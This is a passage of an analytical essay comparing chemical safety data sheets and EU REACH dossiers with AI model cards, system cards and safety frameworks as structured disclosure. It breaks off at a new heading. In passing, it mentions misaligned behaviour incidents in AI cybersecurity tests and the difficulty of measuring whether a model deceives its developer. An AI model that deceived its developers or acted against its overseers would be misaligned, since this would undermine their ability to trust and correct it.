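# What chemical and drug disclosure rules teach about machine-readable AI safety documentation

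## Background: what structured disclosure is and how to judge it

A structured disclosure is a report in which someone other than the author has set the headings, fields or codes. Tax returns and nutrition labels are familiar examples. Chemical suppliers and drug makers have reported hazards in fixed formats for decades. Suppliers describe the hazards of workplace chemicals in safety data sheets, which have sixteen prescribed sections, and US prescribing information for drugs follows headings set by the Food and Drug Administration. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly choose their own layout for reporting their models' risks. Some researchers, standards bodies and software companies want them to use common formats, preferably ones that software can read. Inspectors and academics have spent years measuring how fixed formats affected chemical and drug reports, and their results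 are a reasonable starting point for anyone designing a format for AI.

### Degrees of structure

Suppose that the maker of an invented glass cleaner, which is mostly ethanol (ordinary alcohol), describes its main danger like this:

> Take care with this cleaner near heaters and pilot lights. It gives off a vapour that a spark can light at room temperature, so open a window and keep the bottle shut when you are not using it.

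This is narrative, meaning free text that gives reasons, context or an argument. Someone washing windows can act on it at once, but a warehouse manager who wants to know which of 400 products belong in the fireproof store would have to read 400 such paragraphs. The table shows the same hazard in five forms, each more structured than the one above it.

| Form | The cleaner's hazard in that form |
|---|---|
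| Fixed headings over free text | *Fire hazard:* Gives off a vapour that a spark can light at room temperature. *Handling:* Open a window. Keep the bottle shut. |
| Typed fields | Flash point (number, °C): 17. Boiling point (number, °C): 79. Needs ventilation (yes/no): yes |
| Controlled vocabulary | Flammable liquid category (1, 2, 3 or 4): 2 |
| Validation rule | Reject the form if the flash point is blank, or if it is below 23 with a boiling point above 35 and the category is not 2 |
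| Shared identifier | Main ingredient (registry number): 64-17-5 |

Fixed headings help people more than machines. A reader knows where to look, but software can only extract the text under "Fire hazard", without identifying whether it includes a temperature. A typed field has a name and accepts only one kind of value. If each product's flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour will catch light) is in a numeric field, the warehouse manager can sort all 400 products by flash point in a second.

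Another difficulty is that suppliers might describe the same liquid differently, as "flammable" or "highly flammable". A controlled vocabulary addresses this with a closed list of permitted values that have agreed meanings. For example, in the international classification of chemicals, a Category 2 flammable liquid has a flash point below 23 °C and a boiling point above 35 °C, whoever fills in the form.

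A validation rule is a test that software applies to a submission. The rule in the table would catch an empty slot, or a category 3 next to a flash point of 17. But it can't check entries against the laboratory measurement, so it would accept a sheet on which the supplier had wrongly entered 27 and category 3. The identifier in the last row is the number that chemists everywhere use for ethanol. Software can use it to link the cleaner's sheet to a toxicology file from another organisation, or to find every product on the site containing ethanol.

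A schema specifies which fields a form contains, what type each field has and which fields are required. A document is machine-readable when software can find and compare each value without interpreting prose. An ordinary PDF is not machine-readable in this sense, even though any computer can display it.

Authors use the word "field" in different ways. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a field to hold any mix of free text, structured values and references to other documents. Many of its fields are therefore closer to fixed headings than to slots that accept only a specified type of data.

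### Completeness, accuracy and usefulness

Any of these documents can be judged on three criteria. Completeness is whether it contains everything required. Accuracy is whether its contents are true and supported by evidence. Usefulness is whether the intended reader finds, understands and acts on the information.

A document can be complete, accurate or useful without being all three. The cleaner's form with a flash point of 27 is complete and internally consistent, but wrong. A form with the right temperature and the advice "wear suitable gloves" may be complete and accurate, yet the worker still does not know which gloves to wear. A handwritten card over the shelf that reads "no flames near this" is accurate and useful, but it omits nearly everything a regulator would ask for.

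A check for missing items would have passed two AI system cards that their developers later corrected. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and on September 22 revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 labeled several figures with the wrong model's name until the company corrected them two days after publication.

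Completeness is the easiest of the three to measure, so it is often used as a proxy for the other two. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models vote on whether each topic in a list was "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" in an AI model's public documentation. Some large developers scored around 80 per cent. "Detailed" means specific and actionable, but the procedure does not test whether the statements are true.

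A completeness score also depends on how much the form requires. The base template for AI models in the NIST draft has eight top-level fields, but only the field that identifies the model is required, so evaluation is optional. A document that gives only a model's name and version, with nothing about tests or risks, could conform to the template if its authors had written nothing else that belonged in it. Amironesei and Dunietz allow stricter versions for particular settings, and their default version for datasets requires a good deal more.

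### Readers who need different things

How useful a hazard document is depends on who is reading it. A worker with solvent on her hands needs one instruction. The clinician who treats her needs the ingredient, the likely dose and the expected effects. A buyer wants to compare two products, and a fire crew wants the few facts that matter in the first minutes. A regulator wants the evidence, including the test method and who ran the test. Software needs values of a known type in a known place, but doesn't need the explanation.

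One form rarely serves all of these readers. A bare category number suits software and regulators but means little to most people holding the bottle, while the full test report that satisfies a regulator has too much detail for a fire crew. Amironesei and Dunietz treat this as a trade-off between informativeness and comprehensibility, because the technical detail that some readers can't follow is what others need. They suggest separate versions for separate audiences, and both machine-readable and human-readable copies, but accept that each extra version adds maintenance.

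People don't agree on who the main reader of AI documentation is. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, records what companies and researchers told the agency. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted documents that the "average person" could understand. The Association for Computing Machinery wanted experts and trained members of the community to be able to use them to evaluate a model's effects. Researchers at Berkeley thought the long documents being published at the time were important but did not meet the needs of users or affected people.

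### AI safety documentation in late 2026

Model cards and system cards describe particular models. A model card is a short document on an AI model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in a 2019 paper that many developers still cite. The term "system card" at first meant an account of how several models and other components work together, and NTIA used it that way. OpenAI and Anthropic now use it for a long report, mostly prose, on the testing and risks of a major model.

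Anthropic's June 2026 system card is a 319-page PDF, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose writer admits to skipping parts of it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a web page with a dated change log, and its subjects range from misuse resistance to the company's internal controls. OpenAI warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. A buyer who wants to know whether OpenAI's models are getting safer therefore has to rely on the comparisons OpenAI chose to include.

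Some of the content would fit in a data field but lose most of its meaning there. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only the rating might conclude that the new models had behaved worse.

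Safety frameworks are a third kind of document. They set out a company's policy for all its models, including which capabilities would count as dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that have published a framework. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own account of each revision. Eight pairs had such an account, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not individually identify 64 per cent of the changes, and for 30 per cent they did not indicate even the kind of commitment affected. Zhu worked with language models as coders, and no second person coded independently. The coders disagreed mainly about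 which changes counted as fully announced, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable than the 64 per cent figure.

Zhu also found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label and added no new identifier. Two people can therefore cite the same framework but have different texts. Changing the version number whenever the text changed would have taken the companies almost no effort.

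Law has begun to reach these documents without fixing their format. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with a finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Its operative text lists seven items that a developer must publish with a new frontier model:

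- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- general restrictions on its use

Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all of this in a larger document, such as a system card. The statute doesn't specify a data format, so a developer can comply with a PDF of several hundred pages.

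### What advocates of machine-readable documents expect

The most common hope for structured disclosure is that it will make AI models easier to compare. In 100 model cards from the public repository Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names and licence information under eight. They propose that developers publish 20 to 30 essential fields in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) alongside the PDF.

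NTIA also warned that when layouts are free, readers cannot tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67 per cent from one web collection; the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A free-form document does not show that such a breakdown has been removed. A required field would at least leave a visible blank or a waiver, which is a permitted statement of why the item is missing. This is an inference from how forms work, and the stated reason could still be dishonest.

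The second hope is that software can check disclosures automatically. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, proposes a system card that the developer's build tools generate and test against a schema. A company could then block the release of a product whose card lacked a security contact or listed a hazard with no mitigation status. *PASTA* (2026) describes a related format, Compliance Cards, whose values feed an algorithm that predicts whether a system complies with the European Union's AI Act. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes cards that encode what an AI agent may, must and must not do while it runs, which neither model cards nor system cards cover.

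Warnings can also get lost each time a model changes hands in the supply chain, such as when it passes from its developer to a firm that builds a medical chatbot, and then to the hospital that buys it. Software security partly addresses this problem with CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for known flaws. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose similar identifiers for AI safety hazards. A number such as ASH-2025-0023 would appear in every card and notice about the hazard. With no central registry, each company would issue its own numbers, which they concede could cause overlaps and confusion. They illustrate the design with a worked scenario about an imaginary health assistant, but don't test it.

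Language models complicate the case for structured disclosure because they can now read prose cheaply, so developers might not need to supply values in fields. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models for less than three dollars in total. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents one tool that rearranges existing cards into a standard template and another that writes new cards from a model's repository. Only somewhat more than half of the new cards were fully correct, though most of the remaining errors were minor. Extraction tools also can't recover a test result that the developer never published, and the argument for mandatory fields rests more on this limit than on any difficulty software has with PDFs.

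### Why chemicals and drugs

Few AI developers have worked under a compulsory format long enough to show whether these hopes are realistic. Mamirov and colleagues attribute much of the disorder in AI documentation to its being largely voluntary, and contrast it with regulated industries that have mandatory documents and established enforcement. Chemicals and drugs are two such industries. Companies in them must fill in the forms even if they would rather not, and the forms have been in use long enough for early confusion to settle. Inspectors and researchers have also counted how often information was missing, wrong or unread.

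Laboratories have agreed methods for measuring a chemical's flash point, but there is no agreed method for measuring the chance that an AI model will deceive its developer. A form that fails to get accurate entries for chemicals will therefore probably do no better with AI. Success with chemicals is weaker evidence that a form would work for AI, because that success may have depended on quantities that were easy to measure.

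## Safety data sheets: sixteen fixed headings

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, issued its Hazard Communication Standard in 1983. Since 1985 the standard has required manufacturers and importers to write a safety data sheet for every chemical they judge to be hazardous. OSHA originally specified the kinds of information a sheet had to contain but let suppliers choose the order and headings, so a worker who used products from five suppliers might have had to look for first-aid advice in five different places.

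The *Combustible Dust Study* (2006) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, traces the next steps. In 1993 OSHA and the chemical industry's trade association asked the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to develop a voluntary common format. In 2003 the United Nations published the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), so that suppliers could describe a chemical's hazards in the same way in every country. Its safety data sheets have sixteen headings in a fixed order. OSHA adopted the system in 2012 and gave manufacturers until June 2015 to comply.

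| Sections | Headings | What the supplier enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Identification; hazard identification; composition | Names, telephone numbers, the product's classification, its ingredients and their concentrations |
| 4–6 | First aid; fire-fighting; accidental release | Instructions for emergencies |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage; exposure controls and personal protection | Precautions for normal work, exposure limits, gloves, ventilation |
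| 9–11 | Physical and chemical properties; stability and reactivity; toxicological information | Measurements and test results |
| 12–15 | Ecology; disposal; transport; regulation | Information that mostly matters outside the workplace |
| 16 | Other information | Revision date and anything left over |

Sections 12 to 15 are optional in the United States, whereas the EU requires all sixteen. Appendix D of the OSHA standard requires a supplier who finds no relevant information for a subheading to say so on the sheet. Most of a sheet is prose under fixed headings, but section 9 has places for values such as the flash point, and suppliers fill in part of section 2 from a controlled vocabulary.

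### From a test result to a hazard code

The vocabulary in section 2 has two levels. A hazard class is a type of harm, such as flammability or skin corrosion, and a category is a degree of severity within the class, with 1 as the most severe. Each category has a hazard statement with fixed wording and a code that starts with H. Codes in the 200s stand for physical hazards, the 300s for health hazards and the 400s for environmental hazards. Squelch and Sumner give typical entries in *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, a poster for people who write sheets. A liquid in flammability category 3 has the code H226, and a substance in carcinogenicity category 1B has H350.

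Sodium hydroxide, the caustic soda in many drain cleaners, shows how a supplier gets from evidence to a hazard code. Skin tests measure how long a substance must stay in contact before it destroys tissue. Sodium hydroxide can do so within three minutes, which puts it in category 1A, the most severe in the skin corrosion class. The hazard statement for that category is H314, "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage". The supplier must then add the signal word "Danger", a corrosion symbol and coded precautions, such as P363 on washing contaminated clothing before reuse.

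H314 also covers categories 1B and 1C, in which the damage takes up to one hour and up to four hours of contact, respectively. Someone who sees only the code can't tell these substances from one that burns in three minutes.

Mixtures are harder to classify. The EU's official list classifies a mixture containing sodium hydroxide as corrosive in category 1A from 5 per cent and category 1B from 2 per cent, and as only a skin irritant between 0.5 and 2 per cent. But EU rules also treat a pH of 11.5 or more as a sign that a mixture is corrosive, unless other evidence contradicts it, and a 1 per cent solution of sodium hydroxide has a pH of about 13. A supplier who looked only at the concentration would call the solution an irritant when it might be corrosive, and would probably then recommend the wrong gloves in section 8 and the wrong first aid in section 4.

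Suppliers do this work themselves, and nobody has to approve the sheet before the product goes on sale. In 2018 inspectors from 28 countries checked 3,391 mixtures in a European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) project. Suppliers had misclassified 17 per cent of the mixtures on which the inspectors reached a conclusion, according to ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019). They did better with individual ingredients. When an ingredient had an official EU classification, the classification on the sheet matched it in 93 per cent of cases. Copying an entry from a list therefore seems to cause fewer mistakes than working out a mixture's hazards. For about half of the mixtures, the inspected company had taken the classification from a company earlier in the supply chain, so a single mistake could reach many later sellers.

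### Studies of accuracy

*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) reviewed research from before the US changed its data sheet format. Of the 280 articles retrieved, 24 met the review's criteria. These spanned more than 15 years and included laboratory analyses, site audits, surveys and qualitative studies. Most of those on accuracy found evidence that suppliers had left chemicals off the sheet, including some known to cause cancer or serious allergies. A chemist can detect such an omission by analysing the product, but a reader of the sheet usually can't, because an incomplete ingredient list looks the same as a complete one.

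In *An evaluation of engineered nanomaterial safety data sheets*, Hodson, Eastlake and Herbers (2019) examined sheets written after the 2012 change for nanomaterials, which are often more hazardous than the same material in larger pieces because their particles are so small (roughly 1 to 100 nanometres). In 2016 and 2017 they collected one sheet from each of 86 manufacturers, and discarded 19 because they had no date, although the revision date is mandatory. They gave each of eleven sections between 2 and 4 points, and rated 19 of the remaining 67 sheets excellent, 24 good and 24 (36 per cent) unreliable. Even the "good" sheets relied on general advice such as "use adequate ventilation" and did not address particle size.

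The same sheets did much worse on four questions specific to nanomaterials, such as whether the supplier gave the particle size and whether the toxicity data applied to particles that small. Only two sheets were satisfactory, and 53 (79 per cent) needed significant improvement. Ten suppliers gave the particle size on the sheet, and another 16 gave it only in a separate technical specification, where someone relying on the safety sheet would not have seen it. On sheets for carbon nanotubes and nanofibres, three of 13 suppliers included the exposure limit that the US government's workplace safety institute recommends.

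A supplier can therefore do well on each section and still leave out what makes the product unusual. Some gaps also exist because the research hasn't been done. OSHA does not require manufacturers to test their chemicals, so "no data available" can be an honest and permitted entry. Two sheets with no toxicological information scored 43 out of 44 points.

An earlier review that used the same four questions rated 17 to 33 per cent of nanomaterial sheets from 2007 to 2011 as having sufficient data. The samples differ too much to show that sheets got worse after 2012, but the comparison gives no sign that they improved.

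A more recent analysis of more than 650 sheets found inaccurate hazard warnings on 30 per cent of them, according to Safety+Health's *Inaccurate hazard warnings on many Safety Data Sheets put workers at risk*. On 15 per cent, the supplier had failed to warn that a listed chemical may cause cancer. The analysis came from the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of US labour unions and environmental groups, and Clearya, an app that alerts shoppers to unsafe ingredients. Both have a clear interest in the result, and the BlueGreen Alliance used it to call for stronger rules. The 30 per cent figure depends on how they chose the sheets and what they counted as inaccurate, but some of their examples are hard to dispute. A supplier of vinyl chloride, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies as a known human carcinogen, warned of irritation to the skin, eyes and airways but did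 not mention cancer.

### The EU inspection series

European suppliers have had to provide sheets for hazardous mixtures since 1991. ECHA's Enforcement Forum, a network of national inspection authorities, has organised several rounds of checks since 2009, and the results of the main ones look like this:

| Inspections | What inspectors checked | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Language and headings on 7,049 sheets | 17% of sheets |
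| 2011–2012 | Content of sections 1, 2, 3, 8 and 15 on about 4,500 sheets | 52% of companies |
| 2018 | Content of sections 2, 3, 9, 11, 12 and 16 on 3,134 sheets | 33% of sheets |
| 2023 | New legal requirements and quality of content on more than 2,500 sheets | 35% of sheets |

It would be easy to conclude that sheets became much worse around 2011 and then partly recovered. However, the inspectors were measuring different things.

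In the first REACH-EN-FORCE project, inspectors checked only whether a sheet was in the right language and had the date and the sixteen headings, so a supplier could have passed even if the text under the headings was nonsense. ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 1 Project Report* (2012) warns against reading the 17 per cent as an improvement on an earlier, more detailed project, in which inspectors found fault with 48 per cent of sheets.

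The 52 per cent figure is a share of companies, although the summary of ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* (2013) presents it as a share of sheets. The report's detailed results give it as 580 of the 1,112 companies whose sheets the inspectors checked. ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* also describes it as a rate of companies. Inspectors looked at about four sheets per company, and one faulty sheet was presumably enough for a company to count as deficient. For any single section, they found faults on only 11 to 18 per cent of sheets, so the share of faulty sheets could have been well below 52 per cent. In 2019 ECHA nevertheless compared its new figure of 33 per cent with the old 52 and concluded that quality seemed to be improving. Some or all of that improvement could come from the switch from counting companies to counting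 sheets.

The result also depends on which products inspectors check and where they obtain the sheets. Each country decides which companies and products to inspect, and ECHA cautions that its samples do not necessarily represent the European market. In the 2023 project, Danish inspectors first found that 50 per cent of sheets were non-compliant, but the rate fell to 35 per cent when they requested the sheets directly from suppliers. *Passing REACH Enforcement SDS checks* (2025), published by Ricardo, a consultancy that sells help with sheets, concludes from this that distributors need to keep their copies up to date.

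The 35 per cent in the 2023 project covers sheets with missing content, sheets with wrong content and cases in which the supplier provided no sheet. Two officials who worked on the project said on ECHA's *Safer Chemicals Podcast* that 13 per cent of sheets lacked some of the required elements and subsections, while 27 per cent had information that inspectors considered incorrect or implausible. Checking only for completeness would therefore make the sheets look considerably better than they were.

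New legal requirements account for some of the failures. Since January 2023 suppliers have had to give details of any nano-sized forms of a substance and of any effects on hormones. Information on nano-sized forms was insufficient in 67 per cent of the sheets that needed it, and information on hormonal effects was insufficient in nearly half. These requirements did not exist in 2018, so a sheet could have gone from passing to failing without being changed. Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman, who chaired the project's working group, said that the long-term comparison should be taken "with a pinch of salt".

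Composition (section 3), exposure controls (section 8) and physical properties (section 9) had the most problems in 2023, and Ricardo attributes nearly half of all non-compliance to sections 3 and 8. In section 3, suppliers misclassified ingredients or left out newly required information. In section 8, they often omitted workplace exposure limits or gave too little detail on protective equipment, and in section 9 they left out available data. ECHA also highlighted section 2, where suppliers gave wrong or incomplete classifications, and section 1, where they often omitted the code that links a product to its poison centre notification.

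### Sections that are full but uninformative

ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) describes a smaller project in which inspectors from twelve countries examined 197 sheets one subsection at a time and recorded whether an entry was missing or inadequate. Advice on safe handling was missing from two of 81 sheets and inadequate on 28. Many suppliers had written something like "use sufficient ventilation", which doesn't help an employer who needs to know how much air the fan must move. Information on protective equipment was missing from 19 of 169 sheets and inadequate on 66, usually because the supplier had not specified the material or thickness of the gloves. Most of these problems were inadequate entries rather than missing ones, so a check for empty sections would not have found them.

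The inspectors also had trouble interpreting blanks. Of 109 sheets, 102 had nothing under "control banding", a simplified method of choosing precautions. ECHA's working group suspected that most suppliers had not used the method and so had nothing to report, but a reader cannot tell this from an oversight. A blank under environmental controls might mean that the product does not harm the environment, or that the supplier never considered whether it does.

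The working group recommended that suppliers enter "not relevant" where a section does not apply, and suggested that their software could do this by default. The recommendation is sensible, but the default could make matters worse. "Not relevant" would then appear whether or not anyone had considered the question, and readers would no longer see a blank that might make them suspect an omission.

Copying also causes errors. Some sheets gave another country's exposure limits, apparently because someone had translated the text without replacing the values. Others had a classification in section 2 that did not fit the ingredients in section 3, partly because suppliers often give concentrations as ranges to avoid revealing a recipe. If a supplier classifies a drain cleaner by its true sodium hydroxide content of 3 per cent but enters "1 to 10 per cent" in section 3, the two sections contradict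 each other. To solve this, the working group said that the top of the range must lead to the same classification as the true concentration.

### Whether workers can use the sheets

There is less evidence on the sheets' usefulness than on their accuracy, and much of it is old. Nicol and colleagues found that poor presentation and complex language were consistently associated with low comprehension among workers. Awareness and use of the sheets were also lower than they should have been in the workplaces studied.

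Workers cannot always consult the sheets kept on the premises. In the 2011–2012 inspections, workers formally had access to the relevant information in 93 per cent of the companies checked. ECHA reported that the figure fell to 79 per cent when inspectors looked more closely at what happened in practice.

Sheets have also become more complicated. Tony Musu of the European Trade Union Institute told ECHA that workers now need training to make the best use of them. This is partly because employers use the same sheets to assess risks and choose protective measures, which takes more technical detail than most workers need. The 2023 additions may help employers, but they make the sheets longer for everyone. ECHA advises suppliers to tailor each sheet to its recipients and not to overload it, which is difficult for a company that sells the same solvent to a paint factory and a laboratory.

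### A hazard without a heading

Fine dust from almost any material that burns, including flour, wood and plastic, can explode if enough of it hangs in the air. Three such explosions in the United States killed 14 people in 2003, according to CSB's *Combustible Dust Hazard Investigation* (2006). In two of the three, CSB found that employees and some managers were unaware of the danger partly because the safety data sheets had not clearly warned of it.

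The West Pharmaceutical plant in North Carolina used a slurry of polyethylene powder in water. The slurry was not hazardous while wet, so its manufacturer listed no dust hazard on the sheet, even though it knew the slurry would dry to a powder in normal use. The powder settled above a suspended ceiling and later fuelled the explosion.

The fuel in the explosion at CTA Acoustics in Kentucky was a resin from Borden. On its safety data sheet, Borden identified the resin as a combustible dust and cited the relevant fire safety standard, but it gave no specific warnings and advised workers to sweep up spills. The standard advises against dry sweeping because sweeping raises dust clouds. A similar Borden resin had been involved in another explosion four years earlier.

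The CSB then reviewed the sheets for 140 powders known to be combustible and found no explosion warning on 41 per cent of them. Of the 83 sheets with a warning, only a tenth had it under hazard identification, where users are most likely to look. No supplier gave the measurements an engineer needs to judge the danger, such as the smallest spark that will ignite the dust.

Not all of this was the suppliers' fault. OSHA's list of physical hazards did not mention combustible dust. ANSI's list of properties included the flash point for flammable materials, but no equivalent measurement for dusts. The GHS dealt with dusts only in an annex, without defining the hazard or explaining what a supplier should write. CSB had pointed out the gap to the ANSI committee in 2003, but the committee declined to address it in that revision. A supplier could have followed any of these formats and still omitted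 the hazard that mattered most. OSHA added combustible dust to its definition of a hazardous chemical in the 2012 revision, nine years after the explosions.

The slurry is the more worrying example for AI, though the parallel is an inference. A developer describes a model as it is on release, and a customer may then connect it to a company's email or payment system. If the format covers only the model as shipped, the developer can fill in every field truthfully and still leave out the hazards that arise in use. OSHA had guidance that manufacturers should consider foreseeable uses, but it was in a document for inspectors, which many manufacturers may never have read.

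### What the headings improved

Most suppliers now meet the formal requirements. In the 2023 inspections, suppliers had provided a sheet in about 96 per cent of the cases that required one, and only 5 per cent of sheets were in the wrong language. Most were in the updated format. Delivery and translation are separate legal duties, so fixed headings don't explain those results, but they do let a user find first aid in section 4 whoever made the product.

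Fixed headings also make faults easier to find. The CSB could establish that a dust warning was misplaced only because the format specifies where it belongs. ECHA's inspectors can compare section 8 across thousands of products and direct their advice to the part that fails. This work would be much slower with free-form sheets.

There is little evidence that the headings made the content more accurate. Hodson and colleagues cite a study by Nayar and colleagues of 200 aerospace industry sheets, which found no statistical difference between sheets from before and after 2010. Maciej Baranski, who leads ECHA's work on harmonised enforcement, said on the ECHA podcast that inspectors still find the same wrong classifications and incomplete exposure controls that they found decades ago.

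Weak enforcement may partly explain the faulty sheets. ECHA recorded fines for eight of the 789 companies that broke any chemicals rule in the 2011–2012 inspections. Most of the 789 received advice. Lack of resources is a less convincing explanation, because companies of all sizes had faulty sheets at nearly the same rate.

None of the four EU projects measured whether better sheets make work safer. The Enforcement Forum's next project on workplace chemicals should come closer to measuring this. According to Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project*, inspectors will check in 2027 whether sheets communicate risks accurately and whether employers have implemented the recommended measures.

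## EU chemical submissions: what software can check

The EU controls chemical registration more strictly than safety data sheets. Under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a file on the substance's properties and uses. ECHA issues a registration number only if the file is complete, and without a number the company may not put the substance on the EU market. This principle is usually called "no data, no market". Software does much of the checking, so REACH is a good example of what validation rules can and can't catch.

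### From dossier to registration number

Companies submit the file, called a dossier, in the format of IUCLID, the International Uniform Chemical Information Database. IUCLID is a program for writing dossiers. It is also, in effect, their schema, because it determines which fields exist and what each can hold. Its basic unit is the endpoint study record. An endpoint is a property that a test measures, such as whether a substance ignites by itself or what it does to an animal's organs over several months. Each record contains lists of permitted values, numbers with units, and free-text boxes.

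The amount of data a company must submit increases with tonnage, at thresholds of 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Above 10 tonnes, the company must normally add a chemical safety report, which estimates human and environmental exposure to the substance. Companies that register the same substance must do so jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the hazard data for the whole group, so a gap in that dossier affects every member.

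*New IUCLID user interface* (Mägi, 2019), an ECHA training presentation, describes the remaining steps. IUCLID's Validation assistant lists any failures of the automatic rules, and the company corrects these before submitting. ECHA then checks the dossier for completeness. If the dossier is complete and the company has paid the fee, ECHA issues a registration number. Otherwise, ECHA lists the failures in a letter and sets a deadline for one more attempt. A company that fails again gets no number and no refund, but it can start again with a new dossier.

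Companies that are already registered risk less. If a company's update fails twice, ECHA rejects the new information, but the company keeps its registration number and can go on selling.

### One endpoint, four ways to fill it

Repeated-dose toxicity is the harm a substance does to an animal that receives it day after day. For substances in the highest tonnage band, REACH normally requires a study of this harm that lasts at least 90 days. A company can respond to the requirement in four ways, and ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) explains how to enter each one.

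| Response | What the company enters | What software can check | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study | Test guideline, material tested, results | Whether the required fields have entries | Whether the study was sound |
| Data from a similar substance | The other substance's study and an argument that the two behave alike | Whether the study and the argument are there | Whether the argument holds |
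| A testing proposal | A planned study and the alternatives to animal testing that the company considered | Whether the text box has an entry | Whether the company took the alternatives seriously |
| A waiver | A reason for having no study | Whether the company has selected a reason | Whether the reason applies to this substance |

A company that has a study must also label how it is using the study. ECHA counts a record towards the requirement only if the label is "key study" or "weight of evidence", and software can easily check the label.

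Toxicologists call the use of data from a similar substance "read-across". The company enters the data in an ordinary study record, and ECHA does not allow read-across to be submitted as a waiver. The record therefore contains real measurements, with units and a test guideline, from tests on a chemical that the company isn't registering.

REACH treats new animal tests as a last resort. Before commissioning a 90-day animal study, a company with no suitable data must propose it to ECHA, explain why methods without animals would not be adequate, and wait for approval. Until the results arrive, the record contains only the plan for the study.

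Waivers have their own controlled vocabulary. The company picks a rationale from one list, for example that the study is technically not feasible. It also picks a standard phrase for that endpoint from a second list, or chooses "other" and writes its own justification. The annexes to REACH limit which reasons are acceptable. A company that says a test is impossible must name the method it tried and the property of the substance that prevented the method from working. If it relies on low exposure, it must include the relevant exposure scenarios in the chemical safety report.

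These lists save companies some writing, but companies still have to use judgement. ECHA warns that a listed phrase may not apply to a particular substance. A validation rule can confirm that the company has picked a phrase, but usually can't confirm that the phrase is true.

### A German screening of 1,814 dossiers

In *REACH Compliance* (2015), Springer, Herrmann and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tested how well companies had met these requirements for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes, at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They examined dossiers that companies had registered by 2010. ECHA had already accepted all of these dossiers as complete, since they had registration numbers.

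The team wrote a decision tree for each of eight endpoints, three on human health and five on the environment. They built the trees into a web-based tool that let assessors work through the same questions for every dossier. The team started with 1,932 dossiers and excluded 118, nearly all because the company had relied on data for a whole category of substances.

Of the remaining 1,814 dossiers, 58 per cent were non-compliant because at least one endpoint clearly fell short. The team called another 42 per cent "complex" because no endpoint clearly failed, but the standard procedure could not settle at least one. Only one dossier met the requirements for all eight endpoints.

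For repeated-dose toxicity, 24 per cent of dossiers had valid data from a sufficiently long study, and 120 dossiers (about 7 per cent) had a testing proposal. In 14 per cent, the data were missing or inadequate, often because the company had provided a shorter study but not the longer one, and gave no reason for omitting it. The other 56 per cent remained undecided because the company had waived the study or used substitute data.

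The decision trees worked well when each question had a yes-or-no answer. An assessor can quickly establish whether the dossier contains a study, whether the laboratory followed an accepted guideline and whether it tested the registered substance. Read-across, which uses data on one substance to predict the effects of another, is harder to assess. To decide whether one solvent's effects on the liver predict another's, a toxicologist might have to compare their structures, how the body breaks them down and the quality of the original study. The important considerations differ from one pair of chemicals to the next. About half of the waivers and substitutions for the health endpoints relied on read-across, and Springer and colleagues concluded that such cases need individual evaluation.

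Some waivers were easy to check because the reason for skipping the test is a number that belongs elsewhere in the dossier, so software could compare the two fields. REACH lets a company skip the test for accumulation in living things if the substance's preference for an oily solvent over water, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 3 or less. Most of the dossiers that passed on this endpoint did so with that waiver. A company can also skip a test of how the substance breaks down in water if less than a milligram dissolves in a litre.

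The same distinction probably applies to AI documentation, although this is an inference. If a form required the results of a test for harmful image outputs, software could check the waiver "this model produces only text" against the field for output types. It could not verify "we tested the previous model and this one is similar", which is the AI equivalent of read-across. A form that accepts both reasons should at least record them separately, so that a reviewer knows which ones to read.

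#### How to read the percentages

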